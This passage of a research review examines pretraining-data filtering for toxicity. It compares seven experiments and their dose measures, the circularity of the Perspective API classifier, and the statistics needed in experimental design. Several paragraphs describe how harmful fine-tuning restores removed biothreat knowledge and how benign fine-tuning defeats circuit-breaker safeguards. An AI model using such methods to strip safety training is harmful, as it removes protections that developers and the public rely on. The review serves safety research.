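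The results of Graf and Ji may be compatible, because one team tested models straight after fine-tuning and the other after a further round. If larger models learn more from each example, they would lose more of a planted opinion during SFT and more of the effect of SFT during further training. A large assistant could then show little of its pretrained behaviour after SFT and still return to much of it when trained again. This possibility is worth taking seriously for hostility because the film-review results concern positive and negative tone, which is closer to rudeness than a preference for Boeing is.

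### Why missing knowledge may last longer than a missing tone

Filtering has produced one very durable result, though it concerns technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Scores on questions about biological threats dropped sharply, with no noticeable loss of general ability.

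The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. The models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected only by post-training methods. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. Hawkins and colleagues saw the same kind of relapse with toxicity.

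O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the effects of filtering last for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. For example, a model that has never read the six-digit catalogue number of a museum piece has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, and training on other subjects won't improve those odds. Learning that number won't help the model guess another, so someone restoring the lost knowledge has to supply each fact separately.

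A model needs almost no new information to become rude. A model trained on filtered text has still learned the words "you", "are" and "idiot", and how to put them together. It only has to start using them more often, and a rude example in one conversation can change its tone in many others. Gehman and colleagues made GPT-2 much more toxic with a comparatively small set of toxic documents.

O'Brien and colleagues found some support for the distinction when they tested Maini and colleagues' models, because the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. Still, nobody has removed both kinds of text from the same corpus and then applied the same fine-tuning. The thoroughness of the filters could also explain the contrast. The biology filter deliberately removed too much, whereas toxicity filters that score whole documents can leave abusive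 sentences behind.

Even filtering out knowledge is a safeguard only when the model has to rely on its memory. The filtered models could answer questions on the removed subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. The results of Welbl and colleagues suggested that a toxic prompt can supply hostility in the same way.

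## Whether the dose-response curves can be compared

Two filters can differ in thoroughness even when they use the same classifier and threshold. This is one of several reasons the results of the toxicity experiments don't fit on a single curve. The table compares the designs of the seven main experiments.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | What varied | Range | Amount of text held constant? | Runs per setting | Outcome | Tested after fine-tuning? |
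|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4B | 300,000 steps of 256 sequences | Removal threshold | 0.2 to 0.05 (15 to 78% removed) | Same steps, fewer distinct pages | 1 | Toxic output (Perspective API, human raters) | No |
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5B | 185B | Removal threshold | 0.95 to 0.3 (2 to 39% of C4 removed) | Same tokens, fewer distinct pages | 1 | Toxic output (Perspective API) | Only for recognising toxicity and answering questions |
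| Prabhumoye and colleagues | 357M to 8.3B | 192B or 300B | Labels, removal threshold | 0.5 to 0.35 (4% removed at 0.5) | Yes, with new text | 1 | Toxic output (Perspective API) | No |
| Korbak and colleagues | 124M | 3.32B | Control tokens, filtering, training penalty | One corpus | Same tokens, filtered text repeated | 1 | Toxic output (Detoxify) | Only for language understanding |
| Li and colleagues | 1B | 20B to 26B | Share of 4chan text | 0 to 25% | Clean text constant, total grew | 2 | Toxic output (Perspective API) | Yes, SFT and DPO |
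| Maini and colleagues | 1.7B | 600B | Deleting, rewriting and tagging harmful text | All raw text or only the safest pages | No | 1 | Harmful requests fulfilled | Yes, safety training, then arithmetic |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B | 550B | Text about AI | Almost none, natural amount, about 1% added | Yes, with repeated text | 1 | Misaligned choices | Yes, SFT and DPO, then more fine-tuning |

Only Li and colleagues trained more than one model per setting, and only they measured toxic language after SFT or DPO.

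Readers can easily miss these differences when a paper cites the experiments together. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites Longpre, Li, Maini and others for the claim that models trained on more toxic data recognise it better and are therefore easier to align. Longpre and colleagues tested only whether the models recognise toxic data better, and Maini and colleagues measured responses to harmful requests. Of these three, only the experiment by Li and colleagues tested both parts of the claim for toxic language, and it used one small model.

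### One threshold, several doses

Longpre and colleagues removed 24.2 percent of C4 and 19.3 percent of the Pile with a toxicity threshold of 0.5, but Prabhumoye and colleagues removed only 4.14 percent of their samples with the same threshold. In the C4 data that Welbl and colleagues used, only 0.6 percent of documents scored 0.5 or higher, and a threshold of 0.2 removed 15 percent.

If these percentages measured the same thing, models trained on corpora with higher percentages should write more toxic text. The next table compares models trained without a toxicity filter. Three teams reported results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, so for them the table gives an average weighted by the number of prompts of each kind in RealToxicityPrompts.

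| Corpus | Share scoring 0.5 or more | Text scored | Toxicity probability, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 after a word list (Welbl) | 0.6% | Documents | 0.53 |
| 15 sources (Prabhumoye) | 4.14% | Samples of 2,000 tokens | 0.36 |
| GPT-2's corpus (Gehman) | 4.3% | Documents | 0.57 |
| C4 without a word list (Longpre) | 24.2% | Documents | 0.51 |

The two C4 models had nearly the same weighted toxicity probability, 0.51 for Longpre and colleagues and 0.53 for Welbl and colleagues, although the share of text scoring above 0.5 was reportedly 24.2 percent in the first corpus and 0.6 percent in the second. Dose does have an effect, because when Longpre and colleagues cut that share to 11.7 percent, the probability fell to 0.43, well below what Welbl and colleagues found at 0.6 percent. The models also differ in architecture and sampling method, but these differences are unlikely to hide the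 effect of a real 40-fold difference in dose.

Measuring dose as the share of text removed doesn't make the curves comparable. The mildest filter in the 2021 study removed 15 percent of C4, and the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell by 36 percent. The 0.7 threshold in the 2023 study removed 14.2 percent, and that probability fell by 17 percent.

Even within one study, it matters whether a percentage counts documents or text, because toxic documents tend to be long. In the C4 data of Longpre and colleagues, the most toxic documents are 2.5 times as long as the average. If all the documents scoring above 0.5 are that long, they contain about 60 percent of the text if the 24.2 percent counts documents, but are about 10 percent of the documents if it counts text.

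### Why the percentages disagree

Earlier filtering by word list explains only a small part of the gap between the two versions of C4. Adding books or scientific text can also change the dose, even if the filter stays the same. In the corpus that Prabhumoye and colleagues used, 18 percent of samples from a collection of unpublished books scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 0.1 percent from a collection of health research grants.

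The length of the scored text may have a larger effect. Prabhumoye and colleagues report that Perspective API accepts up to 20 kilobytes of text, or about 4,000 tokens, while Hartmann and colleagues report a 501-character limit. Both reports could be correct if the service accepts long texts but leaves most of each one unscored.

Suppose that 1 percent of all 500-character passages are toxic and that each document contains 20 passages. Scoring only the opening passage would flag 1 percent of documents, while scoring every passage and using the highest score would flag 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent, if toxic passages occur independently. Toxic passages cluster in real documents, so the gap would be smaller, but the choice of scoring method alone could still produce much of the difference between the two versions of C4.

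The later study found 40 times as many toxic pages as the earlier one, and changes to the classifier probably don't explain the difference. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the 2020 prompts in 2023, the average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. If the scores of web pages also fell, the later study should have found fewer toxic pages than the earlier one.

### When the filter also marks the results

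Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Researchers used it to filter pretraining data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Using it for both is circular, because a model can then score well by matching the classifier's mistakes.

For example, suppose an unfiltered model writes 1,000 abusive passages. The classifier recognises 600 and misses 400 that are more subtle. It also flags 300 harmless passages, perhaps because they mention gay people. Filtering the training data with the same classifier removes text like the passages it flags. A model trained on the filtered data then writes only 150 recognisable abusive passages and 75 harmless ones that the classifier flags, but it still writes 400 subtle abusive ones.

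The measured total falls by 75 percent, from 900 to 225, while actual abuse falls by only 45 percent, from 1,000 to 550. The loss of 225 harmless passages also counts as an improvement.

Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective API for filtering because it matched their automatic evaluation most closely. They also scored the output with a separate classifier based on BERT, an earlier language model. After the strictest training filter, the BERT classifier's correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.59 to 0.54, while Perspective API's fell by 0.19. This difference would be expected if using Perspective API for both filtering and evaluation made its scores less reliable.

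Another of their results suggests a different cause. When they filtered the model's output with the BERT classifier instead of Perspective API, Perspective API's scores still correlated less with human ratings (0.35) than the BERT classifier's did (0.62). Perspective API may be poor at finding the few toxic passages that remain after any strong filter.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the training text in some other way, as Longpre and colleagues did with their word list and Li and colleagues did with 4chan. Scoring the output with Detoxify only partly solves it, because Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. Hartmann and colleagues report a warning in Detoxify's documentation that the tool treats profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent.

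### A scale that moved and is about to close

Changes in Perspective API affect how models rank as well as their average scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the existing output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of output scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models to a different rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place.

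The changes also affected the methods unequally. After rescoring, continued pretraining on non-toxic text, which Gehman and colleagues tried in 2020, looked better relative to other methods, and a newer method called UDDIA looked worse. So multiplying old scores by a constant wouldn't make them comparable with new ones.

Researchers can introduce another error by scoring new output with the current classifier while keeping the 2020 labels for the prompts. The current classifier no longer rates many prompts in the "toxic" group as toxic, so models appear to produce less toxic text in response to toxic prompts than they do. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, measured toxicity rose again, especially on toxic prompts.

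Longpre and colleagues did most of their filtering and scoring within a short period, which makes comparisons among their own models safer.

Jigsaw stopped taking requests for larger quotas in February 2026 and will close the service on December 31. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts to estimate how its scores correspond to the released ones. But they won't be able to recover the scores of older versions or score a new model's output, so any new experiment will need a different scale.

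### Pages that report on hatred

A threat and a news report that quotes it get similar toxicity scores. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft tried to separate the two in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025). They sorted web pages into safe pages, toxic pages that promote harm, and topical pages that discuss it neutrally. They covered hate and violence, misinformation and bias, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm.

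Two experts labelled 491 pages for a test. The team split each page into passages of 500 characters, scored them with Perspective API and used the highest score as the page's score. At the best threshold, Perspective API found only 51 percent of the toxic pages, and 80 percent of the pages it flagged were toxic. GPT-4o with detailed written instructions found 79 percent of the toxic pages, and 87 percent of the pages it flagged were toxic.

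The comparison is somewhat unfair to Perspective API because Jigsaw built it to detect rude comments, while about half the toxic labels in the test concerned misinformation and bias, illegal activity or self-harm.

GPT-4o did worse on hate and violence, the subject closest to toxicity. It found 61 percent of the toxic pages, and 27 percent of the pages it flagged were not toxic. Mendu and colleagues attribute this mainly to pages that report on hateful statements or violence without endorsing them, which are still hard to separate from abuse, even for a system designed to do so. They then trained HarmFormer, a model small enough to filter a large corpus, on GPT-4o's labels. It found only 44 percent of the hate and violence pages that GPT-4o had labeled toxic.

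The distinction between promoting hate or violence and discussing it matters because discussion is far more common. Using GPT-4o's labels, the team estimated that 0.3 percent of pages in C4 promote hate or violence and 2.8 percent discuss it. A filter that wrongly removes one in nine of the pages that discuss it therefore removes about as many of them as there are pages in the whole corpus that promote it. Much of the text that an experiment counts as toxic may be news, history and law.

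Mendu and colleagues did not train language models on the filtered text, but they list this as future work. That experiment could show whether removing only the abusive pages lowers toxic output as much as the cruder filters do.

### Three explanations for one curve

Filtering changes the amount of toxic text, the mix of topics and the total amount of text. In the following invented example, any of these changes could explain the result.

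A corpus has 100 billion tokens, of which 20 billion are toxic. Novels and forums make up 30 billion of the tokens, including 15 billion of the toxic ones. A team removes half of the toxic text and then all of it, taking the same proportion from every source. The models' scores for recognising toxicity fall linearly as more toxic text is removed.

| Toxic text removed | Toxic tokens left | Novels and forums left | Total left | Score |
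|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20B | 30B | 100B | 90 |
| Half | 10B | 22.5B | 90B | 88 |
| All | 0 | 15B | 80B | 86 |

The 2-point drop could come from removing 10 billion toxic tokens, 7.5 billion tokens from novels and forums, or 10 billion tokens of any kind. All three explanations fit perfectly, and testing more thresholds would not show which is right. The team needs models for which the explanations predict different scores.

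| Extra model | Score if toxic text matters | Score if topics matter | Score if total text matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 20B tokens at random | 89.2 | 88.4 | 86 |
| Replace all toxic text with new clean text in its usual mix | 86 | 87 | 90 |
| Replace all toxic text with clean text on the same topics | 86 | 90 | 90 |
| Remove 20B clean tokens with the same topics as the toxic text | 90 | 86 | 86 |

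Replacing toxic text with clean text on the same topics would be the clearest test of toxicity itself, but none of the seven experiments did this. Prabhumoye and colleagues used replacement samples, so a smaller corpus can't explain their results, but a change of topic could. Welbl and Longpre repeated the remaining text, which rules out shorter training as an explanation but not the loss of topics or variety. The 4chan design removes no clean text, though the forum's topics and style could still affect the results. Labelling keeps all the text and topics but doesn't vary the dose. The control by Trhlik and colleagues comes closest to the last row of the table, though they didn't match the topics.

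Even with the right design, a comparison requires enough training runs. If chance typically moves a model's score by 1 point, the difference between two single models typically varies by about 1.4 points, and a gap of 2 points or more would appear by chance about one time in six. To distinguish a score of 86 from 87 with reasonable confidence, the team would need about eight models of each kind.

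### From billions of tokens to trillions

The best evidence that these results apply to larger models comes from Prabhumoye and colleagues. Their filter lowered the toxicity probability by 14 to 19 percent in models with 357 million parameters, by 16 to 19 percent in models with 1.3 billion, and by 20 percent in the model with 8.3 billion. The effect on base models was about the same across this 23-fold range of sizes.

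Their results are less informative about longer training. At both smaller sizes, the filter helped slightly less after 300 billion tokens than after 192 billion. The differences in toxicity probability are only 0.01 or 0.02, so they could easily be due to chance. No one has run a controlled toxicity experiment on trillions of tokens to check.

Experiments with small models can also miss an effect entirely. When Longpre and colleagues studied the age of pretraining text, they found that each year's gap lowered performance by an average of 0.41 points in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 0.08 points in models with 20 million. A team that had trained only the smaller models would probably have concluded that the age of pretraining text hardly matters. Experiments with small models could likewise miss subtler effects of toxic text.

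The models differ more in length of training than in size. Based on nominal model sizes, Li and colleagues trained on 20 to 26 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 4,000 for OLMo-2-1B. The dose that worked best in their experiment is therefore a poor guide for a developer training on trillions of tokens.

The effect of filtering on general performance may also change with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites anecdotal evidence that looser filters work better with more computing power, and its own experiments on general performance suggest the same. A strict toxicity filter that reduces a small model's performance only slightly could reduce a large model's more if its developers are already running short of text.

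A large base model trained on less toxic text will probably also write less of it, since this held across several corpora, filters and model sizes. The small experiments are much weaker evidence about what remains after post-training. Graf and colleagues found that planted opinions faded more in the larger models they tested, while Minder and colleagues found that the effect of early reflections on values grew with scale. Because scale had opposite effects in these studies, extrapolating from a model with 1 billion parameters to a current assistant is mostly guesswork.
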